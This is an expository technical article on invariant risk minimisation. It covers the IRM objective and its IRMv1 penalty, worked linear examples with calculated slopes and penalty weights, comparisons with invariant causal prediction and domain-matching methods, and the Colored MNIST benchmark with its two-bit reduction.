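# Invariant risk minimisation, its assumption of a shared representation, and why features are hard to separate

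## Environments, invariant features and the IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on data from new ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

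An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as the photographs from one country or the records of one hospital. The cow example has two environments: cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from the first country and 90% of those from the second. Suppose camels stand in deserts at the same rates (80% and 90%) and the two animals are equally common. Then a picture with a green background shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Background colour is therefore a *variant feature*, one whose relation to the label changes between environments (many papers say "spurious"). The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because a given shape is equally good evidence of a cow in both countries. A *shortcut* is a variant feature that a model relies on because it predicts the label well in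 training.

A *representation* $\Phi$ is a function that turns an input $X$ into features. A classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, which maps $X$ to $w(\Phi(X))$.

### Average error and worst-case error

The risk, or expected loss, of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average loss. The colour rule is right 85% of the time on the pooled cow and camel pictures, so ERM strongly favours it.

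Shape would predict the label even better than grass, so it isn't obvious why training fails to find it. One explanation, from Lopez-Paz's *Against All Likelihood* (2026), is that the network quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most examples, then memorises the labels of the minority that contradict it. Training error reaches zero, so the failure appears only on new pictures of cows on beaches. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of shuffling pooled data hides the problem further, because it erases which picture came from which country. That record is the only evidence in the data that grass is a less stable sign than shape.

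What one would like to minimise is the worst-case risk

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment the predictor might meet, including those nobody has sampled. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) Only the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ are available, so a natural substitute is to minimise the worst risk among those. This turns out not to help much. Under standard regularity conditions, Arjovsky and colleagues prove, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. It amounts to ERM with different weights, and since grass predicts "cow" in both countries, no reweighting of the two removes the incentive to use it.

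### The IRM problem

IRM adds a constraint instead:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in every training environment } e,$$

where $v$ ranges over all classifiers. In words: among all representations on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, find the one that gives the lowest total error. If $\Phi$ reports only background colour, the best classifier answers "cow with probability 0.8" to green in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single $w$ is optimal in both, and the constraint rules $\Phi$ out. If $\Phi$ reports shape, one $w$ serves both countries.

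For the two commonest loss functions the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. Fix a value $h$ of the representation. Under squared error, the expected loss from predicting $w(h)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - w(h))^2 \mid h] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h) + (\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h] - w(h))^2,$$

and the classifier can only affect the second term, so the best choice is $w(h) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h]$. Under cross-entropy with a binary label, if the true probability of label 1 is $q$ and the classifier outputs $p$, the expected loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. This is smallest at $p = q$, which is again the conditional expectation. A classifier with no restriction on its form can take the best value separately at every $h$. One classifier is therefore optimal in both $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

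$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. The last clause matters: a representation whose values never overlap between environments passes for free.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) illustrate a violation in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. Among all patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness, 85% might be ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that prediction would then have a different relationship to illness in each hospital. If 90% are ill in both, and the predicted probability also matches the actual rate at every other output, the classifier is *calibrated* in each hospital, and it meets the condition above with its own output as $\Phi(X)$.

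A stronger condition concerns the whole distribution of the label and not just its mean. With $E$ for the environment,

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X),$$

that is, once $\Phi(X)$ is known, the environment carries no further information about the label. For class labels the two conditions coincide, since the class probabilities are themselves expectations, and Lopez-Paz states IRM in this form for cross-entropy. In regression they come apart. If one laboratory measures the label with a noisier instrument than another, the expected label given the features can match while the spread does not. IRM tolerates that. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, accordingly call the match of expectations the minimal requirement among invariant learning methods.

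### The practical version, IRMv1

The IRM problem is hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a single loss, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. The first term is the ordinary training error. In the second, $w$ is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1.0 that multiplies the output. If a small rescaling of all outputs would lower the error in environment $e$, the gradient is nonzero, so the dummy classifier is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between training accuracy and invariance, and setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers ERM.

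In the cow example, suppose cow is coded as $+1$ and camel as $-1$, the loss is squared error, and the predictor outputs $+a$ for green and $-a$ for beige. The best $a$ is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second, and ERM gives 0.7. There the gradient is $+0.14$ in the first country, where the outputs are too large, and $-0.14$ in the second, where they are too small. ERM stops at 0.7 because the two gradients cancel in the pooled data. IRMv1 squares them before summing, so they cannot cancel. But the squares add up to only about 0.04, against a total training error of 1.02, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty would have little effect.

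The gradient penalty changes smoothly as the variant feature enters $\Phi$. A penalty on the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment would jump when the feature enters at even a tiny scale, because the best classifier multiplies it back up. $w$ must also stay fixed, since otherwise training could shrink $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

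The penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces. Under squared error the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)(\Phi(X) - Y)]$, which is one number per environment, while matching the conditional expectations requires a separate equation for every value $h$. A predictor that satisfies all those equations, with its own outputs as the shared expectations, has zero penalty. The converse fails because $\Phi(X) = 0$ everywhere also has zero penalty, regardless of how the labels are distributed.

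### Two other meanings of "invariant"

Other methods of learning across environments impose a different independence. Next to IRM's condition, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, there are two common ones:

- Marginal matching, $\Phi(X) \perp E$: the features have the same distribution in every environment. Domain-adversarial training does this. As *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes it, a second classifier tries to tell the environment from the features, and a reversed gradient trains the features to defeat it.
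- Class-conditional matching, $\Phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$: the features have the same distribution within each class.

A feature can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a toxin makes 80% of exposed people ill, and 20% of unexposed people also fall ill. In hospital A, 50% of patients were exposed; in hospital B, 90% were. Exposure meets IRM's condition because the risk of illness given exposure status is the same in both hospitals. It fails marginal matching because the exposure rates differ. It also fails class-conditional matching, because 80% of the ill patients in A were exposed, compared with about 97% in B. The only representation of exposure that passes either matching test is a constant, so enforcing either one would discard exposure even though it causes the illness.

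The label can also cause the feature. Suppose the feature is a symptom that 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones show in both hospitals, so it passes class-conditional matching. If half of the patients in A and 90% in B are ill, a patient with the symptom is ill with probability 80% in A and 97% in B. The symptom therefore fails IRM's condition, even though the biology is identical in the two hospitals.

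The appropriate condition thus depends on what causes what, which is the main thesis of Wang and Veitch (2022) in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. Their example of the symptom pattern is screening for diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, where the disease affects the picture and clinics differ in lighting and cameras. IRM's condition fits when the stable features cause the label. Marginal matching fits a third pattern, such as predicting whether readers find a review helpful when the correlation between the reviewer's cheerfulness and that verdict differs between books and electronics. Behnam and Wang (2026) add in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that a wrong choice is actively harmful, because class-conditional matching removes precisely the causal signal when the features cause the label.

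Marginal matching has a further weakness when class proportions change. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where half the labels are positive in one environment and nine tenths are positive in another. Matched features force the classifier to predict positives equally often in both, so a classifier that is perfect in the first must misclassify at least 40% of the second. Its accuracy there can be as high as 60%, not the maximum of 20% that they state. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) also favours class-conditional over marginal matching when class proportions vary, but shows that class-conditional matching is still insufficient for unseen environments.

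### How much separation IRM needs

A representation is *disentangled* when separate underlying factors occupy separate coordinates or blocks of coordinates. In the full form, each factor, such as position, orientation or lighting, has its own single coordinate. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) connects this with the idea that each factor should, in principle, be independently manipulable.

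IRM needs much less. For any invertible map $\Psi$,

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi),$$

so if $\Psi$ jumbles the features, a classifier can unjumble them, in the same way in every environment. It does no harm for horns, hump and leg length to share coordinates. Background is another matter. If $\Phi$ carries it, and it adds information about the label, the best classifier in each country will use it to a different degree and the constraint fails. So the separation that counts is between two blocks, invariant and variant, and IRM doesn't even have to keep the variant one.

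*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims for this two-block separation and uses a small example to show that a representation can keep all the information in the input without separating the blocks. Suppose the invariant factor stays at 2 while the variant factor moves from 1 to 2. If the first coordinate, which should hold only the invariant factor, instead holds the invariant factor plus the square of the variant one, it moves from 3 to 6. Subtracting the square recovers the original coordinate, so no information is lost, but the "invariant" coordinate now varies. Whether the data determine the two blocks is a question of *identifiability*, the property that the data distribution fixes the underlying factors up to stated ambiguities.

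### What IRM takes for granted

Lopez-Paz, who proposed IRM with three others, now accepts that the evidence that it outperformed empirical risk minimisation (ERM) was limited. The method depends on five assumptions, any of which can fail independently of the others.

1. An invariant representation exists. The symptom above shows that this is no formality, since a shift in how common the illness is was enough to break it. Wald and colleagues exclude any direct effect of the environment on the label, because with one the relation between input and label could be arbitrarily different in a new environment.

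2. The model can extract it from the input. Pixels mix shape with background, and $\Phi$ must be flexible enough to undo the mixture. Arjovsky and colleagues give a tiny case of insufficient flexibility: if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments, the only invariant *linear* rule is to predict zero, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$.

3. It predicts well. A constant representation meets the constraint whenever the average label is the same everywhere, and Tang and Liu warn that perfect invariance of this sort is of little practical use.

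4. The training environments vary enough, and in the right respects. Had cows stood on grass 85% of the time in both countries, grass would have counted as invariant. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, builds its training sets with shortcuts of deliberately different strength for this reason. Two random halves of one dataset provide no variation, while a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance itself. Variation can also be too orderly: if viewpoint and lighting always change in a fixed combination, Hua and colleagues observe, some other combination of them may never change and so passes for invariant content.

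5. The penalty detects violations, and training finds a solution where it is low. IRMv1 checks one derivative per environment, and Wald and colleagues note that this misses some of the invariances the original problem requires. Its loss is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists poor optimisation among the ways IRM fails, next to environments that are too few and representations that collapse to something invariant and uninformative.

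## A linear model with one cause and one effect

The 2019 IRM paper tries the method out on a model with only two input variables. Arjovsky and colleagues generate them, and the label, as follows:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

This is a *structural equation model*, in which each equation computes one variable from others plus its own noise term. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. An *intervention* replaces one of the equations. The predictor has to work under any replacement of the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, even one that fixes $X_2$ at a million, and under any noise variance for $Y$ up to some finite limit.

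A linear regression on $X_2$ alone has slope $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$. A regression on both inputs has coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

| Inputs | Best rule, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Best rule, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1 \cdot X_1$ | $1 \cdot X_1$ | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.976\,X_2$ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
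| both | $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$ | $0.048\,X_1 + 0.952\,X_2$ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. Lopez-Paz, who still uses the example in 2026, points out that it is also the causal regression. But its training error is more than ten times that of the other two, so ERM doesn't choose it. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM gives about $0.06\,X_1 + 0.94\,X_2$.

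That rule does badly even under a mild change. If $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1, its error is 0.88, while predicting from $X_1$ gives an error of 0.1. If someone fixes $X_2$ at a million, the rule predicts $Y$ to be about 940,000.

### What a small leak does

Suppose a representation separates the two variables almost perfectly, and reports $h = X_1 + 0.1\,X_2$. (The leak figures below are a fresh calculation from the model's variances, not results from the paper.) For a leak of size $b$, the best slope on $X_1 + bX_2$ is

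$$\frac{(1+2b)\,\sigma^2}{(1+2b+2b^2)\,\sigma^2 + b^2}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, this gives slopes of $12/12.21 \approx 0.9828$ in the first environment and $24/24.41 \approx 0.9832$ in the second. They are nearly equal because the environment matters only through the $b^2$ in the denominator, which is 0.01 here. $h$ still violates the IRM constraint, but detecting the violation from data would take about 33 million examples per environment, enough to put the two slopes two standard errors apart.

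The leak also lowers the training errors from 10 and 20 to about 8.2 and 16.4. But if $X_2$ is fixed at a million, the feature rises to about 100,000 and the prediction to about 98,000, while $Y$ stays within a few units of zero. So a feature that is almost invariant on the training data can still give arbitrarily bad predictions outside it.

Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to return an approximately invariant solution when the data follow an approximately invariant model, and they see this as an advantage over causal discovery methods that accept or reject hypotheses at a threshold. Even if they are right, the advantage is limited, because a small coefficient on $X_2$ protects only against moderate changes in $X_2$.

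### From the constraint to IRMv1

To turn the constraint into a penalty, one has to measure how far a classifier $w$ is from optimal in each environment. Under squared error the best linear classifier has a closed form,

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e],$$

and the obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues test it on the representation $\Phi(X) = (X_1, cX_2)$ with $w = (1, 0)$, where $c$ sets how much of $X_2$ gets through. At $c = 0$ the penalty is zero, as it should be. For any other $c$, the best classifier when $\sigma^2 = 10$ is $(0.091,\ 0.909/c)$, and the penalty works out as $0.826\,(1 + 1/c^2)$, which is 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,300 at $c = 0.01$. It therefore gets worse as the representation approaches the right answer, then drops to zero at the answer itself. Gradient descent would move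 away from the solution. A large $c$, meanwhile, has a low penalty. (They write that the penalty approaches zero there; with these numbers the limit is 0.83.)

Their remedy is to undo the matrix inversion and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the optimum:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $\sigma^4 c^2$, which is 1 and 4 in the two environments at $c = 0.1$ and falls smoothly to zero as $c$ approaches zero.

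The classifier still has to stay fixed, but it hardly matters at which nonzero value, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change. So take $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Then only the first coordinate of the representation affects the prediction, and one may as well let $\Phi$ output a single number and set $w = 1$. This looks as if it throws away the representation altogether. For linear predictors, however, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the scalar is enough: a coefficient vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when

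$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every environment } e.$$

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when one rescales $v$, and its square is the IRMv1 penalty. The formula involves only the risk, so it is also defined for cross-entropy and neural networks, although the proof does not cover them.

### How large the penalty weight has to be

Compare two predictors under IRMv1. If $\Phi(X) = X_2$, the error is 1 in each environment, since $X_2$ differs from $Y$ only by noise of variance 1. The gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[X_2(X_2 - Y)] = 2$, so the penalty is 4 in each. If $\Phi(X) = X_1$, the errors are 10 and 20 and both penalties vanish. The total losses are therefore

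$$2 + 8\lambda \quad \text{for } X_2, \qquad 30 \quad \text{for } X_1,$$

and $X_1$ has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5. This too is a calculation from the model, not a figure in the paper.

A threshold of 3.5 sounds manageable, but it is only where those two predictors tie. IRMv1 searches over all combinations $aX_1 + bX_2$, and mixtures do better than either. Minimising the loss over $a$ and $b$ gives:

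| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Total training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 28.5 |

Some weight on $X_2$ survives at every finite $\lambda$. To see why, write out the zero-gradient condition for $aX_1 + bX_2$:

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

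Each environment gives one such equation, whose solutions form an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$. The two ellipses meet only at $(1, 0)$, the causal rule, and at $(0, 0)$, the rule that always predicts zero. At $(1, 0)$ they touch without crossing, and their common tangent points along the $b$ direction. A small step in that direction, with $a$ adjusted to keep the penalty small, adds only about $0.8\,b^4$ to the total penalty but lowers the training error by about $60\,b$. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the two changes balance near $b \approx (19/\lambda)^{1/3}$, so reducing $b$ to a tenth requires a penalty weight a thousand times larger.

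This may help to explain the settings people use in practice. The sample code at the end of the IRM paper multiplies the training error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty as it is, which amounts to $\lambda = 100{,}000$. (Its environments have different noise levels from the ones here, so the table doesn't apply to it directly.)

### Scrambled inputs and Theorem 9

So far the cause and the effect have been in separate columns, but a photograph would mix them together. The IRM paper therefore considers inputs $X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ holds the invariant factors, $Z_2$ holds the variant ones, and $S$ is a matrix that mixes them in the same way in every environment. The learner sees only $X$, which has $d$ coordinates. Theorem 9 gives conditions under which invariance across the training environments extends to all the others.

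- The label is linear in the invariant factors: $Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \epsilon^e$.
- The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. Its variance may change between environments, and $Z_2^e$ may depend on both $Z_1^e$ and $\epsilon^e$ in any way.
- Some matrix $\tilde S$ recovers $Z_1$ from $X$ exactly, whatever the value of $Z_2$.
- The training environments lie in *linear general position*.

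The third condition assumes that clean separation is possible. If the dataset recorded only the column $X_1 + 0.1\,X_2$, no $\tilde S$ would exist. The best slopes would be 0.9828 and 0.9832, and the only exactly invariant linear rule would be to predict zero.

Linear general position makes precise the idea that environments should differ enough. Let $r$ be the rank of the representation matrix $\Phi$, that is, the number of independent features it keeps. For every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

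$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e],$$

one for each training environment, must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The number of environments must also exceed $d - r + d/r$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment, but the coefficients $\Phi^\top w$ differ from the correct ones, $\tilde S^\top\gamma$, by a nonzero vector $x$. Substituting the equation for $Y^e$ into the optimality condition shows that $\Phi$ maps all the vectors above to zero. This is impossible, because a matrix of rank $r$ maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space to zero, and these vectors span a space of higher dimension. So $\Phi^\top w$ must equal $\tilde S^\top\gamma$.

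The argument needs many environments, but it does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or a particular type of intervention. With ten invariant and ten variant factors, so that $d = 20$, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 12 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 39. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) later gave a simpler threshold for Gaussian features, requiring more environments than variant dimensions.

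Arjovsky and colleagues call their count of environments pessimistic, because two often sufficed in their experiments. They also prove that general position holds for almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$, but their two-variable example is an exception. The feature $2X_1 - X_2$ has covariance $2\sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2 = 0$ with $Y$ for every $\sigma^2$, so the best slope on it is zero in any number of environments that differ only in $\sigma^2$. If $X_2$ is instead set to a constant, the best slope becomes $\tfrac12$. The feature is therefore invariant in training but not in the new environment, which general position at rank 1 would have ruled out. This does no harm here, because a feature with slope zero has no predictive value and its training error (60 in total, against 30 for $X_1$) eliminates it.

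In the linear-Gaussian setting of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the label shifts the average of the variant features. If that shift is the same in every environment, the invariant directions cannot be identified, no matter how many environments or samples there are.

Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem for nonlinear representations. They had hoped to show that each environment's constraint removes one degree of freedom, as in the linear case, so that enough varied environments would leave only the invariant predictor. They report that they could neither formulate a nonlinear version of general position nor prove that it usually holds. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) begins with a variant of the same example in which the environment can change all three noise levels. It also notes that IRM guarantees generalisation to unseen environments only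 in the linear setting, which excludes the photographs that motivated the method.

The paper's own linear experiments extend the example to ten-dimensional causes and effects, sometimes scrambled and sometimes with a hidden common cause. With three training environments and 1,000 samples, IRMv1 estimated the causal and non-causal weights more accurately than the competing methods in all eight versions, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

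### Selecting variables instead

An older approach, *invariant causal prediction*, doesn't learn a representation. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) collect every model whose predictive accuracy is stable across experimental settings, and show that this collection contains the causal model with high probability. In practice, the method tests each subset of the observed variables and returns the variables common to every subset that passes. The returned set may be empty, but it rarely includes a variable that isn't a cause.

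In the two-variable example, the method selects no variables because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the errors from $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM accepts $X_1$ because it compares only the expected label given $X_1$ across environments. The method also has to test subsets of the variables, which takes time exponential in the number of variables, and it assumes that the columns of the dataset are meaningful quantities, which pixels are not.

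A combination of variables can also be invariant when no informative subset of them is. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* has a toy model similar to the IRM example. A background variable $C$ has correlation $\rho$ with the label $Y$, and $\rho$ changes between environments. The inputs are $X_1 = C + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y - C + \text{noise}$. Suppose $C$, $Y$ and both noise terms have variance 1, and $\rho$ is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The best slope on $X_1$ alone then changes from 0 to 1/4, and the slope on $X_2$ alone changes from 1/3 to 1/4. The coefficients also change if $Y$ is regressed on both inputs together. But $C$ cancels in the sum $X_1 + X_2$, so the slope on the sum is 1/3 in both environments.

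The same freedom can backfire, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) show in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They study situations in which someone publishes a predictor and the people it scores then change their own data in response, as when a driver picks a different car colour to get a cheaper insurance quote. In one of their examples $Y$ is pure noise with variance 1, and the inputs are

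$$X_1 = \delta_e + Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \delta_e + \text{noise},$$

with a common offset $\delta_e$ that depends on the environment. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ removes the offset. Its relation to $Y$ is identical in every training environment, however many there are, and the rule $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ has error $\tfrac23$, where always predicting zero has error 1. IRM's criterion is met in full. Then an intervention replaces $X_1$ with independent noise and leaves $X_2$ alone. The error becomes $1 + (2 + \delta_e^2)/9$, worse than predicting zero and without limit as the offset grows.

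The training data don't distinguish this case from the previous one. The sum $X_1 + X_2$ was safe because the process generating the inputs from $Y$ and $C$ stayed fixed, and the difference was unsafe because that process could change. Kühne and colleagues conclude that selecting subsets is safer when one knows little about future interventions, but concede that a learned function can be better when the interventions belong to a known class.

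They also show that the choice of loss can make the constraint ineffective. Suppose $X_2$ is a copy of a binary label with 10%, 20% and 30% of the values flipped in three training environments. Under a loss that counts mistakes, the best classifier in all three is "copy $X_2$", so $X_2$ satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. This classifier has an average training accuracy of 80%, compared with 75% for the true cause, but its accuracy falls to 20% in a test environment where 80% of the values are flipped. Under squared error, $X_2$ would violate the constraint, because the probability of the label given $X_2$ differs between environments.

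### More than one invariant set

Even when subset selection works perfectly, the answer need not be unique. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, characterises the invariant sets exactly, using the stronger condition that the whole distribution of $Y$ given the set stays the same across environments. If no environment changes how $Y$ arises from its direct causes, those causes form an invariant set. Adding any variable that $Y$ does not influence keeps the set invariant, because that variable carries no information about $Y$ once the direct causes are known. The direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set only if leaving out a cause and including an effect also each produce a visible change between environments.

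Patel checked this on eight simulated models small enough to test every relevant subset. The test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added such a variable to the true causes. If the invariant set were unique, the figure should have been near zero. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires similar conditions for a single set to be identifiable, and also requires that variant variables do not exactly compensate for an invariant variable that the set omits.

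A redundant variable of this kind does not harm prediction given enough data, since its correct weight is zero, but other kinds of non-uniqueness matter more. In the two-variable model, if the noise in $Y$ stays at variance 10 and only the spread of $X_1$ changes, the best rule in every environment is $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$, with error 0.91 instead of the 10 from using $X_1$ alone. The effect $X_2$ is now an invariant feature, because nothing disturbs the way it arises. Patel's second condition excludes this case by assumption. Kühne and colleagues make use of it. Their preferred set, the *stable blanket*, contains the causes of $Y$, those effects that the permitted interventions cannot disturb, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that it predicts at least as well as the causes alone in every permitted environment, but this guarantee no longer holds if an intervention does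 disturb $X_2$.

A worse problem arises when two predictors are both invariant and the wrong one has the lower training error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs such a case with two inputs that take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and environments that differ only in a number $\theta$ between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, the rule $0.3\,x_2$ has a lower loss than $0.3\,x_1$ in all of them. Over the full range of environments, however, the worst-case loss of $0.3\,x_2$ is 0.5, the same as always predicting zero, while that of $0.3\,x_1$ is lower. IRM fails here even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because its objective selects the invariant predictor with the lowest training error.

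Patel also ran a linear version of IRMv1 on a much harder task, which was to find four direct causes among 1,000 variables with five environments. At every sample size from 250 to 2,000, all four variables it selected were wrong. Linear invariant causal prediction found half the causes at the largest size, with no false positives. The comparison is a little unfair because IRM is designed for prediction rather than identifying causes, and it is based on only eight repetitions. Five environments are also far fewer than Theorem 9 requires, which is more than 1,246 for $d = 1{,}000$ and a representation of rank 4.

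## Coloured digits and their two-bit version

The linear theory doesn't reach images, so the 2019 paper tested IRM on an artificial image task. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues give each picture a label and a colour in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get 1.
2. With probability 0.25, the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
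3. The picture becomes red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the two colours swap with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

Digit shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in the test, so minimising training error favours colour. The paper reports these accuracies, averaged over ten runs of a small fully connected network:

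| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

No rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% on average in training, so ERM's 87.4% means that the network had also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model, even though nobody had specified that colour should be ignored. This was the headline result in 2019, but it is somewhat optimistic because IRM's settings were chosen partly using the test environment.

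Colour is also unusually easy to remove. The network receives each picture as two grids of 14 by 14 pixels, one for red and one for green, and a red digit leaves the green grid empty. Adding the two grids gives the greyscale picture, and comparing their totals gives only the colour. Both operations are linear and exact, whereas no such sum removes the grass from a photograph of a cow. But the network still has to learn the operation, so *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes digit and colour as "quite 'entangled'" in this input format.

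The mix of digits and the proportion of each label are the same in all three environments, so digit shape satisfies marginal matching, class-conditional matching and IRM's own condition. Marginal matching would still be unreliable, because about half the pictures are red in every environment and so colour satisfies it too. But Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve the task as well as IRM does. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence for IRM's condition over class-conditional matching.

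### Reducing the task to two bits

Pritish Kamath, Akilesh Tangella, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro replace the images with two inputs, $X_1$ for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input equals $Y$, except that the sign of $X_1$ flips with probability $\alpha$ and the sign of $X_2$ flips with probability $\beta_e$. Only $\beta_e$ changes between environments. Colored MNIST corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta_e$ equal to 0.2 and 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the test.

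There are only four possible inputs, so all that matters about a representation is which of them it lumps together. By IRM's condition, the expected label within each group must be the same in every environment. These are the main cases:

| Group of inputs | Expected label | Constant? |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = +1$, either colour | $1 - 2\alpha$ | yes |
| $X_2 = +1$, either digit | $1 - 2\beta_e$ | no |
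| $X_1 = X_2 = +1$ | $\dfrac{1-\alpha-\beta_e}{1-\alpha-\beta_e+2\alpha\beta_e}$ | no |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree | 0 | yes |

Checking every possible grouping shows that only three representations are invariant: a constant, $X_1$ itself, and whether the two bits agree. The first and last give no information about the label, so the best prediction from either is zero. Under squared error, the only invariant predictors are therefore $f = 0$ and $f = (1-2\alpha)X_1$. Any two environments with different values of $\beta_e$ are enough to establish this.

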